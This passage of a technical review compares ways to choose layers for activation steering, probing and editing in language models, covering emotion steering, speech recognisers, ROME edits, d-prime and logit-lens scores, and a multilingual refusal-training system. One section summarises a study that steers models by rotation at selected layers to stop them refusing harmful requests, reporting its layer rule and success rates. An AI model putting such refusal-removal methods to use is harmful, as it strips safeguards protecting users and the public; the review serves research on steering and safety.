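Wang and colleagues propose that, for steering to work well, a layer must already represent the emotion clearly but come before the model has settled on a word. They applied the logit lens to the Qwen model and found that the word for the target emotion typically entered the 50 most probable tokens at layer 23. The probe had reached 95 per cent of its maximum by layer 20, and steering worked best at about layer 19. On this explanation, steering at layer 27 fails because it comes too late.

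The exact order of these events is uncertain. Steering peaked at layer 18 with the weaker strength and at layer 20 with the stronger one. The probe also levels off at layer 20. An advance prediction that steering would peak within four layers of layer 23 holds for a peak at layer 19 but not at layer 18. Another prediction, that the emotion word would become probable before the probe levelled off, was wrong.

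A formula expresses the two requirements:

effect at layer L ∝ max(0, probe accuracy at L − θ) × max(0, last layer − L − τ)

The first factor is zero until the probe passes a threshold θ. The second shrinks as fewer layers remain and reaches zero when only τ are left. Wang and colleagues searched for the best θ and τ in each model separately:

| Model | θ | τ | Predicted best layer | Measured best layer |
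|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.54 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.24 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.24 | 0 | 10 | 19 |

The first two successes are weak evidence because θ and τ are both adjustable and only have to match one peak per model. In Phi-4, τ = 14 rules out every layer from about 17 onward, so the predicted layer sits at the cutoff. Fitting θ and τ also requires already knowing the best steering layer. A fairer test would fit them on some models and predict the peak in others.

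MiniCPM is more informative because the formula failed there even with two free parameters. Its probe score peaked at layer 10, with many layers remaining, so the formula could not explain a steering peak at layer 19. Wang and colleagues suggest a third factor: a model may not respond to steering before a minimum depth. Since steering had no clear effect in MiniCPM, the measured peak could also be noise.

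The general idea is more plausible than the formula. It explains why, when probe accuracy keeps rising with depth, choosing the layer with the highest accuracy tends to give one that is too late for steering.

### Speech recognisers: a moved probe and unchanged errors

Speech recognition is a useful comparison because the outcome, the percentage of words the system gets wrong, is easy to measure. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis, 2026) tested whether steering could reduce errors for groups of speakers with higher error rates. The tests used three recognisers, Whisper, HuBERT and Wav2Vec2, each with a 24-layer encoder that turns sound into hidden states. Probes on these states predicted the speaker's recorded sex very well, accent moderately and age poorly. The researchers then shifted the hidden states of the group with more errors toward those of a group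 with fewer, using either a difference-in-means vector or the weights of a probe.

For some combinations of model and label, they compared probe accuracy at each layer with the largest reduction in errors that steering there achieved at any strength:

| Model and label | Steering vector | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, sex | Difference in means | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Whisper, sex | Probe weights | −0.29 | 0.16 |
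| HuBERT, age (Speech Accent Archive) | Probe weights | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| HuBERT, age (Common Voice) | Difference in means | 0.64 | 0.001 |

With difference-in-means vectors, the best probe layer for age in HuBERT was 13 and the best steering layer was 12, so the probe would have been a good guide. For sex in Whisper, the best probe layer was 9 and the best steering layer was 23. Steering this late in Whisper's encoder can still work because the encoder is followed by a decoder, a second stack of layers that produces the transcript. Depth within the encoder is therefore a poor measure of how much processing remains.

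The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Steering had small effects everywhere, and taking the best of several strengths at each layer favours lucky results. If differences between layers are mostly noise, no diagnostic can predict them. In 22 follow-up runs of selected settings, nine error reductions had intervals entirely below zero, but all nine were smaller than 0.7 percentage points.

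The follow-up runs also show that a probe's reading predicts the outcome poorly. The table gives the share of clips that a probe at the next layer assigned to the target group, along with the change in word errors for the steered group.

| Intervention | Share before | Share after | Change in word errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, sex | 5.5% | 99.9% | −0.24 |
| HuBERT, teens toward forties | 17.9% | 98.5% | −0.44 |
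| HuBERT, Spanish toward English speakers | 2.8% | 47.2% | −0.68 |
| Wav2Vec2, male toward female | 8.1% | 99.9% | +0.12 |

The largest improvement came with the smallest shift in the probe, although it involved only 36 clips. In Wav2Vec2, the probe shifted almost completely, but the error rate rose only from 36.76 to 36.88 per cent, which is closer to no effect than to harm. Bourrel and colleagues conclude that researchers should check separately whether an attribute is readable, whether the change reaches later layers, and whether the task improves.

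In the Wav2Vec2 run, the change did not last to the final layer, where the probe assigned 40.6 per cent of the steered clips to the target group, compared with 39.7 per cent without steering. In Whisper, the change persisted, and the probe assigned 96.5 per cent of the steered clips to the target group at the final layer, yet steering reduced errors by only 0.24 points. Fading can therefore explain why steering failed in Wav2Vec2, but not why it helped so little in Whisper.

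### When later layers undo a change

The effect of steering also faded in *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models follow stories. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rated how happy, sad or frightening a story was after each sentence, and the researchers trained probes to predict these ratings from the hidden states. Adding a probe's weight vector only at layer 9, where the probes were close to their best, did not change the ratings. Probes at later layers showed that the shift disappeared within a few layers. When the researchers added probe vectors at every layer from 7 to 14, the shift lasted to the output.

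Bigelow and colleagues attribute this to self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for a disturbance. But a difference-in-means vector at a single layer did change the ratings, which later layers should have prevented if they corrected every disturbance. The type of vector therefore mattered, perhaps more than the layer.

A linear probe's weight vector and the difference-in-means vector can point in very different directions. Suppose two groups of hidden states differ by 2 in one dimension, where the noise has a standard deviation of 2, and by 0.2 in another, where the standard deviation is 0.05. The best linear probe divides each difference by the noise variance, which gives weights of 0.5 and 80. It is 98 per cent accurate and relies almost entirely on the second dimension. The difference-in-means vector, (2, 0.2), points almost entirely along the first, about 84 degrees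 from the probe's weights. If later layers respond mainly to the first dimension, adding the probe vector does almost nothing.

The fading could also occur without any active correction. Each layer has its own probe, so the added vector may still be in the residual stream but lie in directions that the later probes ignore. Later layers also add to the stream, so a vector of fixed length can become a smaller part of it.

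There is separate evidence of active correction, however. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) describes layers partly reversing one another's contributions on nearly every token, in ordinary runs with no intervention. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that self-repair is really a counterweight that was already active before anyone disturbed the network. In GPT-2 Small, on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name, the response of a component r follows a straight line:

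E(r) = own(r) + γ(r) · λ

Here λ is the signed strength of the signal, own(r) is the part of the response that does not depend on λ, and γ(r) is a fixed slope. The intervention could reach ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens). Seven of them followed this law, and all seven worked against the signal.

If the same law held for steering, counterweight heads with slopes adding up to −0.6 would cancel 60 per cent of an added vector's effect at any strength. Steering after those heads would avoid the loss, which would favour later layers, but the need to act before the output is settled favours earlier ones. Probe accuracy measures neither effect. The law comes from one task in a very small model, so applying it to steering in larger models is speculative.

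A model can also correct for steering in the text it generates instead of in its layers. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes went off topic under steering, then returned to the question while the steering continued. The study identified 26 directions associated with these corrections and set them to zero. On new prompts, this reduced the correction rate, originally 5.0 per cent, by 30 to 45 per cent. A measure of steering based only on the next token would miss this behaviour.

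### Removing clusters to see whether they matter

Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropy Cliffs*, tested directly whether a model depends on its clusters. They gave five models multiple-choice questions and recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer. At some point in each model, the variance suddenly became concentrated in fewer directions and the hidden states grouped by correct answer letter. The silhouette score rose at the same point. For example, it rose from 0.02 to 0.27 between layers 23 and 24 of Qwen3-8B on one question set.

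The researchers then removed the ten directions of greatest variance from one layer at a time and measured the model's final accuracy on another question set. The table compares removing them just before the layer where the clusters normally appear with removing them at that layer.

| Model | Layer where clusters appear | Silhouette there | Accuracy change, removal one layer earlier | Accuracy change, removal at that layer |
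|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27 | 0.23 | −1.6 points | −37.9 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 0.27 | −0.4 | −3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 0.11 | −2.2 | −26.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15 | 0.07 | −1.3 | −14.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 19 | 0.10 | −7.1 | −34.0 |

In four models, this is good evidence that the removed directions mattered, and removing them did the most damage at the layer where the silhouette suddenly rose. Of the results here, this is the strongest support for using a cluster score to find an important layer. However, in every model the ten directions held more of the variance at that layer than one layer earlier (63 per cent against 38 in Qwen3-8B), so removing them there was also a larger disturbance. Removing an equal amount of unrelated variance would have been a useful control.

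In Qwen3-8B, by contrast, removal eliminated the clusters at layer 24, but they formed again around layer 28, and accuracy fell only from 85.6 to 82.4 per cent. The clusters at layer 24 were therefore not essential to the answer, because the model could rebuild them from information that the removal had left intact. Having more layers left does not explain the recovery, since Llama-3.1-8B had 15 layers after the intervention, compared with 12 in Qwen3-8B, and still lost 26 percentage points of accuracy.

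In Coskun and colleagues' experiments, a higher silhouette score did not predict more damage from removing directions. Qwen3-8B had the highest score and the least damage, and the rank correlation between score and damage across the five models was about −0.1. They grouped questions by answer letter rather than meaning, so a sharp rise in the score may show where the answer becomes ready for output. That layer need not be a good place to change how the model understands the question. They also did not steer the models toward another answer, so their results do not show which layer would steer best.

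### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

One might expect causal evidence to choose layers better than geometry does. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this for factual knowledge and found that it did not. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The experimenter adds noise to the subject of a prompt such as "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original hidden states a few layers at a time. With p for the probability of the right answer,

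tracing effect = [p(restored) − p(noised)] / [p(original) − p(noised)]

An effect of 1 means that restoring those states fully recovers the answer.

The editing method ROME changes one weight matrix so that the model gives a new, false answer. The layer to edit was chosen using average tracing results. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and edited each fact at nine different layers. If tracing showed where to edit, edits should have worked better at layers with a larger tracing effect for that fact. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts had their largest tracing effects at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editing within layers 4 to 9 changed them successfully.

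They also used regression to measure how much of the variation in editing success each factor explained:

| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures are a little less striking than they appear. ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation among the good layers for tracing to predict. Much of the 94.7 per cent probably reflects the failure at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried four other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and three other editing procedures. In these tests, the layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the task was to recover the true answer from a noised prompt,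 which is the situation tracing creates.

Their explanation is that information about a fact builds up over many layers, and a strong edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, finding where a model normally carries a fact is a different problem from finding where a change would be most effective. Tracing was still useful for choosing which token to edit. It pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

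The main result also held with a second model, a second data set and a method that sets hidden states to zero instead of restoring them, but the models had at most 6 billion parameters and the prompts were short English statements of fact. Editing also changes weights permanently, while steering changes hidden states during a run. The study is therefore a reason not to assume that a patching result identifies the best steering layer, but it does not measure how often that assumption fails.

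Later work on training found a closer link between geometry and the effects of intervention. Liu and colleagues (2025), whom Coskun and colleagues discuss, used CKA to find the layers whose hidden states differed most from those of the next layer. They then fine-tuned or froze individual layers, and the effects were largest at the layers CKA had identified. This result is a reason to consider CKA when deciding which layers to retrain, but it does not carry over directly to steering, which leaves the weights unchanged.

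## Intervention experiments: layer scores computed along the steering direction

Steering moves the hidden state along one vector, while a silhouette score depends on distances in every direction. In the two-cloud example from the theory section, adding noisy dimensions shrank the silhouette almost to zero, but the clouds stay 6 standard deviations apart along the line between their centres, however many dimensions are added. A score that measures only this separation ignores variation unrelated to the behaviour, so it should compare layers more fairly.

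A linear probe also uses a single direction, but it may differ from the one the experimenter will inject. In the earlier example where the probe direction and the difference-in-means vector were 84 degrees apart, the best probe was 98 per cent accurate. Along the difference-in-means vector, the same two groups are only about one standard deviation apart, and a threshold halfway between their means would classify 69 per cent of the examples correctly. The 69 per cent figure is more relevant to someone planning to inject that vector.

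Neither figure reflects how the later layers respond to the vector. The only way to tell how much this matters is to compare the figures with measured steering effects.

### The discriminability index

The discriminability index d′ starts by giving each training example a coordinate along the steering vector. With m for the midpoint between the two group means,

κ(h) = 2 (h − m)·v / ‖v‖²

so the mean of the examples that show the behaviour is at +1 and the mean of the others is at −1. The index is the gap between the groups divided by their typical spread:

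d′ = |mean κ(with) − mean κ(without)| / √(½ [var κ(with) + var κ(without)])

On the training data the gap is always 2, so a spread of 0.65 gives a d′ of about 3.1. If both groups are normally distributed, a threshold at the midpoint misclassifies about 6 per cent of examples. The hidden states needed to build v are enough to compute d′ at every layer without running the model again.

Earlier work had used d′ to predict which data sets would produce effective vectors at one fixed layer. Hundia and colleagues tested whether it can choose the layer. Their models were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and the five behaviours were sycophancy, survival instinct, preference for immediate rewards, hallucination and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). For each behaviour they used 300 multiple-choice questions to build the vectors, 50 to choose the strength and 50 to measure the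 result. They expressed each result as

share of best gain = (accuracy at chosen layer − unsteered accuracy) / (accuracy at best layer − unsteered accuracy)

Steering at the layer with the highest d′ recovered a median of 83 per cent of the best gain. Trying the top three layers and keeping the one that did best on the validation questions recovered 97 per cent, using 15 steered runs instead of 110.

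Although the median shortfall was four percentage points, the top layer recovered less than two thirds of the best gain in five of the 15 combinations of model and behaviour. For hallucination, it fell short of the best layer in all three models. In Llama, for example, steering at the top layer raised the hallucination rate from 36 to 48 per cent, compared with 80 per cent at the best layer. For sycophancy in Llama, steering at the top layer lowered accuracy from 86 to 82 per cent. These figures are also imprecise, because each one rests on only 50 test questions, so the median shortfall amounts to two questions.

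The sweep covered only layers 10 to 31 of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers, leaving out the first ten and the last ten, because earlier studies had found little effect outside the middle of the network. The "best layer" is therefore the best within a range chosen from earlier results.

Hundia and colleagues also did not compare d′ with a fixed choice of layers, which is a more serious gap. In Llama and Qwen, the best layer was between 11 and 18 in nine of the ten cases, so always trying layers 12, 14 and 16 might have worked nearly as well without computing d′.

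### Longer text and single responses

To test longer text, Hundia and colleagues instructed each model to show a behaviour or its opposite and built vectors from the resulting responses. They used 128 pairs of responses for training and 32 prompts each for validation and testing, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. How well d′ chose layers depended on which hidden states went into the vector:

| Task | Hidden states used | Top layer | Top three layers |
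|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Open-ended text | Average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Open-ended text | Last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Open-ended text | Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

The 100 per cent is also a median, and some cases fell below it. With averaged states, for example, the top three layers raised Llama's survival-instinct score from 0.23 to 0.50, while the best layer raised it to 0.76.

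When the vectors came from the last token of the response, d′ peaked at later layers than the best ones for steering. For three behaviours in Qwen, d′ was highest between layers 24 and 30, while steering worked best between layers 14 and 18. The last token summarises a finished response, so the two groups may be easy to tell apart at layers too late to change what the model writes. The emotion study in the previous section found a similar pattern with probes.

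High d′ values are also not comparable across these settings. When d′ was computed at the last token of the prompt, with an instruction to show the behaviour still in the context, the highest value ranged from 5.2 to 29.3. With averaged responses it never exceeded 6.9, yet the choice of layer was slightly better.

At high steering strengths, Gemma repeated a single phrase over and over, but the judge still gave one such response +3 for corrigibility on a scale from −5 to 5. Hundia and colleagues therefore discarded any combination of layer and strength that produced fewer than 29 fluent responses out of 32.

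They also tested whether κ predicts the outcome for a single input. After steering, they ran the unsteered model on the finished output and checked whether its κ was positive. In multiple choice, the correlation between the sign of κ and the behaviour was 0.92 to 1.00 for hallucination, corrigibility and immediate rewards, but only −0.07 to 0.30 for survival instinct and sycophancy, where d′ was lower. In open-ended text, the prediction was near chance for most combinations. In most of the exceptions, every steered response showed the behaviour, so there were no failures to compare with the successes. A score that is good enough for choosing a layer may therefore not be good enough for monitoring individual responses.

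### How much d′ pure noise produces

Hundia and colleagues computed d′ on the same examples they used to build the vector, which inflates d′. The following derivation of the size of that inflation is this report's own.

Suppose the label has nothing to do with the hidden states, and draw n examples for each group. The two sample means still differ by chance, and v is that difference. In a principal direction where the states have variance λ, the difference between the means has variance 2λ/n. Adding up all directions gives

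‖v‖² ≈ (2/n) Σλ

The vector leans toward the directions with the most variance, so the variance of the states along v is about Σλ²/Σλ. The squared gap between the groups along v is ‖v‖², and dividing it by this variance gives

d′ ≈ √[(2/n) (Σλ)²/Σλ²] = √(2 × effective dimension / n)

where the effective dimension is the participation ratio from the theory section.

| Effective dimension | d′ from noise, 128 examples per group | d′ from noise, 300 examples per group |
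|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 4,096 | 8.0 | 5.2 |

With 300 examples per group, pure noise at an effective dimension of 4,096 would look like nearly perfect separation. Real language models usually have a much lower effective dimension, but it varies from layer to layer, so noise can change how the layers rank. Suppose a behaviour has a true separation of 2 at two layers, one with an effective dimension of 100 and the other 1,000, with equal variance in all effective directions. With 300 examples per group, d′ on the training data is about 2.2 at the first layer and 3.3 at the second. On new examples, the same two vectors would give about 1.9 and 1.2, so the training score favours the layer with the worse vector.

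Contrast pairs reduce the problem because both responses follow the same prompt. Whatever the prompt contributes to both hidden states cancels out of v, though it still adds to the spread within each group. If the two states in a pair have a correlation of 0.9 in every direction, the noise values in the table are multiplied by √(1 − 0.9), or about 0.32, so 5.2 becomes 1.7 and 0.8 becomes 0.26. The noise doesn't shrink this way if the examples with and without the behaviour come from different prompts, as in most comparisons of harmful with harmless requests.

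The better remedy is to use held-out data, building v from half the pairs and computing d′ on the other half, with the sign of the gap kept instead of its absolute value. Chance differences in the first half do not recur in the second, so pure noise gives values scattered around zero. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results uses all the data without running the model again. Keeping all versions of a prompt in the same half matters for the same reason as in the resampling section.

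The noise floor does not overturn the results above, because Hundia and colleagues checked the chosen layers against measured steering. In multiple choice, survival instinct had the lowest d′, peaking at 1.7 to 1.9 depending on the model, yet the top-scoring layer recovered 75 per cent of the best gain in Gemma and all of it in the other two models. Hallucination reached a d′ of 5 to 6, but its top-scoring layer recovered much less of the best gain. A d′ of 2 therefore does not prove that a separation is real, but it is not a reason to give up on steering a behaviour either.

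Rules with a fixed cutoff are more vulnerable to noise. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses each layer's steering vector to classify the same data used to compute it, then steers at every layer with an F1 score above 0.7. With unpaired examples and a classification threshold midway between the groups, a layer containing only noise would pass once its effective dimension exceeded about 0.55 times the number of examples per group, or about 55 for groups of 100.

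### The logit-lens score

Billa proposed a score that includes a rough estimate of how the model will respond. It is the share of prompts for which the most likely token under the logit lens at a given layer is the right answer:

A(layer) = (number of prompts whose top logit-lens token is correct) / (number of prompts)

This score measures whether the output projection can decode the answer from a layer's states, on the reasoning that a vector built from such states will push directly toward the answer. It is not strictly a score along the steering vector.

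The main test used Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, numbered from 0, and five families of prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and "The opposite of hot is". For each family, Billa picked one target answer, subtracted the mean state of the other prompts from the mean state of prompts with that answer, and added the difference to the states of the other prompts. Billa then measured the rise in the probability of the target word. The table compares the layer chosen using the logit lens with the best layer from a full sweep and with a rule that always steers at layer 24, the second-to-last.

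| Family | Prompts with the target answer | Layer with highest score | Best steering layer | Share of best effect | Share at layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 10 | 24 | 24 | 100% | 100% |
| Analogies | 3 | 24 | 24 | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic | 74 | 23 | 23 | 100% | 92% |
| Word changes | 4 | 24 | 23 | over 99% | over 99% |
| Geography | 56 | 25 | 22 | 0.1% | 79% |

In four of the five families, the score was highest at the best layer or one next to it. In the fifth, geography, it was highest at the last layer, where steering had almost no effect. Billa then excluded the last layer, arguing that the logit lens behaves abnormally there, and the score was highest at the best layer for geography too. The exclusion is sensible, but it removes the only failure among the five families, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

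Always steering at layer 24 is a strong baseline. It matched the score in three families and did worse by 8 percentage points in arithmetic and 21 in geography. Billa emphasises a comparison with the middle layer, a common default, where steering had almost no effect on any family. In a demonstration, the vector from London to Paris changed Gemma's completions at layer 22 but not at layer 13. This shows that the middle layer is a bad place to steer facts of this kind, but not that each family needs its own score. Two of the successes depend on vectors built from only three or four prompts with the target answer.

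The comparison with the trained probe from the previous section, which was accurate at every layer, is more convincing. Steering at the probe's most accurate layer recovered 87 per cent of the best effect in arithmetic, 40 per cent in geography and about 1 per cent for sequences. A version of the logit lens with a learned correction did poorly for similar reasons, so the methods that were better at finding information were worse at choosing where to steer. The corrected lens could read answers several layers earlier than the plain version, but steering at the layers it favoured recovered only 47 per cent of the best effect for sequences, 8 per cent for analogies and nothing for arithmetic.

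Depth could explain much of the score's success, because both the score and the steering effect are near zero in early layers and rise toward the end. Across the 130 combinations of family and layer, their rank correlation was 0.78. After Billa controlled for layer number, the partial correlation was 0.51, and four of the five families were still individually significant, the exception being geography at 0.37. The control treats the effect of depth as linear, but both curves stay flat for most of the network and then climb sharply, so some of the remaining correlation may still come from depth. In a second check, none of 10,000 shuffles of the steering effects within each family matched the original correlation, but shuffling also destroys any relation to depth, so this check can't rule out depth as the explanation.

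Billa also used the score to predict which concepts can be steered at all. Across up to 24 pairs of opposites in each of five models, a concept's highest score had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that scored zero and did not respond to steering. Among concepts scoring above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models and at least 0.84 in the other three.

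A more direct measure projects the steering vector itself through the output matrix and checks how strongly it favours the target word. Across concepts, this predicted steering success somewhat less well than the logit-lens score did, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.84 in three models. But it did explain why steering barely worked for parity (whether a number is odd or even), even though the logit lens could often decode it. The vector's projection ranked the target word below more than 13,000 others.

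The logit-lens score requires a known answer that is a single token. "France" qualifies, but no single token stands for sycophancy or a paragraph-long refusal. Billa suggests using the first token of an answer or averaging over several steps, but leaves systematic testing to later work. The requirement is even harder to meet for translated prompts, because a word that is one token in English may be several in Swahili.

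### Agreement between contrast pairs

Separation along v can be low even when every pair of examples agrees on the direction. Suppose each response that shows a behaviour lies exactly 1 unit further along v than its partner, while the prompts vary along v with a standard deviation of 2. Then d′ is only 0.5, even though adding v reproduces the difference in every pair and a score for agreement would be at its maximum.

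Robertson and colleagues measured agreement by the average cosine similarity between all pairs of difference vectors:

alignment = mean of cos(v(i), v(j)) over all i ≠ j, with v(i) = h⁺(i) − h⁻(i)

They took these differences at the last token of the prompt, but the vectors they injected were averaged over response tokens, and these steered better. They therefore scored different vectors from the ones they used for steering.

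The study covered 20 concepts, such as humour, hedging and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each concept had 500 difference vectors. The outcome was the average of two judge ratings out of 100, one for how strongly the text expressed the concept and one for its coherence. An optimisation algorithm had 50 trials to find a good combination of layer and strength, in place of a full sweep. The baseline was the same algorithm with every layer available.

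Restricting the search to the 15 layers with the highest alignment reduced the average number of trials from 13.7 to 8.2 for coming within 5 per cent of the best result. The best result changed by only 0.16 points on average, but results were noticeably worse for 8 of the 60 combinations of concept and model, by up to 10.8 points. For the Golden Gate concept in Gemma 2 2B, alignment was highest in early layers, but the best steering layers were 24 and 25. Such failures occurred mainly where alignment varied across the layers differently in the prompt and in the response. Adding the top 15 layers from the response in those cases reduced the number of failures from eight to four.

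Searching fewer layers is faster almost regardless of which ones remain, so the time saved does not show that alignment is a good way to choose them. The experiment lacks a control that searches 15 random layers or a fixed band in the middle. The published list of best settings allows a rough check, again calculated for this report. A fixed band of 15 layers contains the best layer for 19 of the 20 concepts in Gemma 3 27B (layers 28 to 42), 19 in Gemma 2 2B (layers 11 to 25) and 15 in Llama (layers 24 to 38), or 88 per cent overall. The 15 layers with the highest alignment included the best one in 75 per cent of cases, or 83 per cent with the correction. The comparison favours the fixed bands because they were chosen using the same list of best settings. Still, it suggests that one band per model, learned from a few concepts, could compete with a score computed separately for each concept.

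### Choosing several layers at once

Steering at several layers can have a stronger effect than steering at one, but there are too many combinations to test them all. A 32-layer network has 201,376 sets of five layers. *LayerNavigator* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) instead scores each layer individually and steers at those with the highest scores. The score combines separation with consistency, and it needs no extra data because it reuses the hidden states already collected to build the steering vectors. The paper reports better control of behaviour than with existing ways of choosing layers, although the method's top layer shifted under adversarial rewording, as described in the resampling section.

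Scoring layers one at a time assumes that layers that work well individually also work well together. Two neighbouring layers may both score highly because the second receives the first one's residual stream, and steering at both may then work like steering more strongly at one. Lower-scoring layers that are further apart could work better.

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, use a yes-or-no rule. They choose one direction for the whole network, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts at the layer where it agrees best with the other layers. At each layer, they project the mean states of both groups onto that direction and steer only if the projections have opposite signs:

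steer at a layer if (mean of harmful states · direction) × (mean of harmless states · direction) < 0

Their intervention also differs from the usual one, since it rotates the hidden state within a plane instead of adding a vector, and so preserves its length. The aim was to stop models from refusing harmful requests. An ablation on 104 test prompts compared the rule with simpler ways of choosing layers, and a classifier counted harmful responses:

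| Layers steered | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite signs | 74% | 85% | 68% |
| All layers | 31% | 55% | 28% |
| Late half | 4% | 0% | 24% |
| Early half | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Random half | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The differences are far too large to be sampling noise. Steering at all layers includes every layer the rule selects, so steering the additional layers must have done harm. Dang and Ngo found that steering everywhere made small models repeat themselves or switch language. One of their three automatic judges classified much of this broken text as unsafe, and gave steering at all layers a score of 98 per cent in the smallest model.

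The design favours the rule, however. Dang and Ngo picked the rotation angle that worked best with the layers their rule selected and used it for every alternative, although steering at more layers may well call for a smaller angle. They also chose these three models because the method had already done well on them. Good layer selection was not enough on its own. When they kept the selected layers but used an earlier rotation formula that does not preserve length, the success rate fell to 3 per cent or less in all three models.

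The opposite-sign rule also depends on where zero lies. If the group means project to +1 and −1 at one layer and to +5 and +3 at another, the groups are equally far apart, but only the first layer qualifies. A constant offset makes no difference to d′ or to adding a vector. A rotation turns the state around the origin, so the position of zero may matter there. The rule could therefore work for rotations but choose layers poorly for ordinary steering, which adds a vector.

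### Why the studies favour different depths

| Study and score | Task | Layers searched | Result relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundia and colleagues: d′ | Multiple choice | 10 to 31, one at a time | 83% of best gain (top layer), 97% (top three) |
| Hundia and colleagues: d′ | Open-ended text | 10 to 31, one at a time | 33–89% (top layer), 90–100% (top three) |
| Billa: logit lens | Next word | All 26, one at a time | Over 99% in four families, 0.1% in the fifth |
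| Robertson and colleagues: alignment | Open-ended text | Top 15 compared with all, one at a time | Best rating changed by 0.16 points out of 100 |
| Sun and colleagues: separation and consistency | Control of behaviour | Several at once | Best set unknown |
| Dang and Ngo: opposite signs | Refusal of harmful requests | Several at once | Best set unknown; 68–85% success, compared with 28–55% for all layers |

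The best layers were 22 to 24 out of 26 for single words in Gemma-2-2B, mostly 11 to 18 out of 32 for multiple choice in Llama and Qwen, and mostly 28 to 34 out of about 60 for open-ended text in Gemma 3 27B.

The length of the answer can't be the whole explanation, because the multiple-choice answers were also single tokens. What the vector represents is probably more important. Billa built each vector from prompts that share one answer, so near the end of the network it can push the output almost directly toward that word. In the multiple-choice data, the answer that shows the behaviour is A as often as B, so the letters largely cancel out of the vector. That leaves something like a preference for immediate rewards, and an intervention close to the output leaves too few layers to convert that preference into the matching letter.

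Another reason to steer earlier in open-ended text is that later tokens can attend to the steered states of earlier ones at every layer above the intervention. A change in the middle of the network can therefore influence the plan of a whole response. A change just before the output mostly favours the same few words at every position, which may produce repetition instead of the intended behaviour.

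The number of steered layers also affects the comparison. When only one layer is steered, the strength must be high enough for that layer to produce the whole effect, but when several are steered, each push can be smaller, and a layer that is too weak alone may still contribute. A ranking from single-layer sweeps therefore does not carry over to sets of layers, and the success rates that Dang and Ngo report are not comparable with the shares of best gain in the other studies.

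Among the studies that steered one layer at a time, only Billa compared the score with fixed depths, and there the second-to-last layer did almost as well. The sweeps behind the other results already contain most of the data for a fairer test. For each behaviour, this test would find the layer that worked best on average for the other behaviours in the same model, then compare the gain there with the gain at the layer the score selects. If the score can't beat this rule, it only identifies where the model is easy to steer in general, which a researcher could find once and reuse for every behaviour.

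## Case report: safety training at a layer chosen by silhouette score

LASA is a complete safety system built on a layer chosen by silhouette score. Yang and colleagues, who presented it at the ACL language-processing conference in July 2026, wanted safety training in a few languages to protect a model in many. They trained models to refuse harmful requests in English, Chinese and Korean, then tested them in ten languages. After ordinary safety training, Qwen2.5-7B answered almost no harmful requests in English but about half of those in Swahili. They argue that the model understands the Swahili requests well enough but has learned to refuse only in the languages that dominate its safety training.

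### From a layer to a refusal

Yang and colleagues define the semantic bottleneck as the layer with the largest gap between the query and language silhouettes. They freeze the model and train a small classifier on that layer's hidden states to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then fine-tune the model to use the classifier's verdict. If the classifier flags a request, the system inserts a short text before the reply, stating that the query is harmful and that the model should refuse in the user's language. Otherwise the model replies as usual.

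The choice of layer therefore determines only where LASA reads information. Nothing alters the hidden states at the bottleneck, and the verdict reaches the model as text. So LASA's success is no evidence that the original network uses the geometry at that layer, or that steering there would work well.

The selection rule also groups the data by individual question, while the classifier has to separate harmful questions from harmless ones. The query silhouette is high when every question lies apart from every other, including one harmful question from another. A layer could place all translations of each question on a single point and still scatter the harmful questions randomly among the harmless ones, leaving the classifier no pattern to generalise from.

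### The chosen layers

In Llama-3.1-8B, the query silhouette rises toward the middle of the network and falls again, while the language silhouette does the opposite. Yang and colleagues found similar curves in Qwen3-8B and in three sizes of Qwen2.5. They report the chosen layer for seven models, and the last column here adds the layer halfway through each network for comparison:

| Model | Layers | Chosen layer | Relative depth | Halfway layer |
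|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 14 | 43.8% | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 19 | 67.9% | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 29 | 60.4% | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 29 | 45.3% | 32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 21 | 58.3% | 18 |
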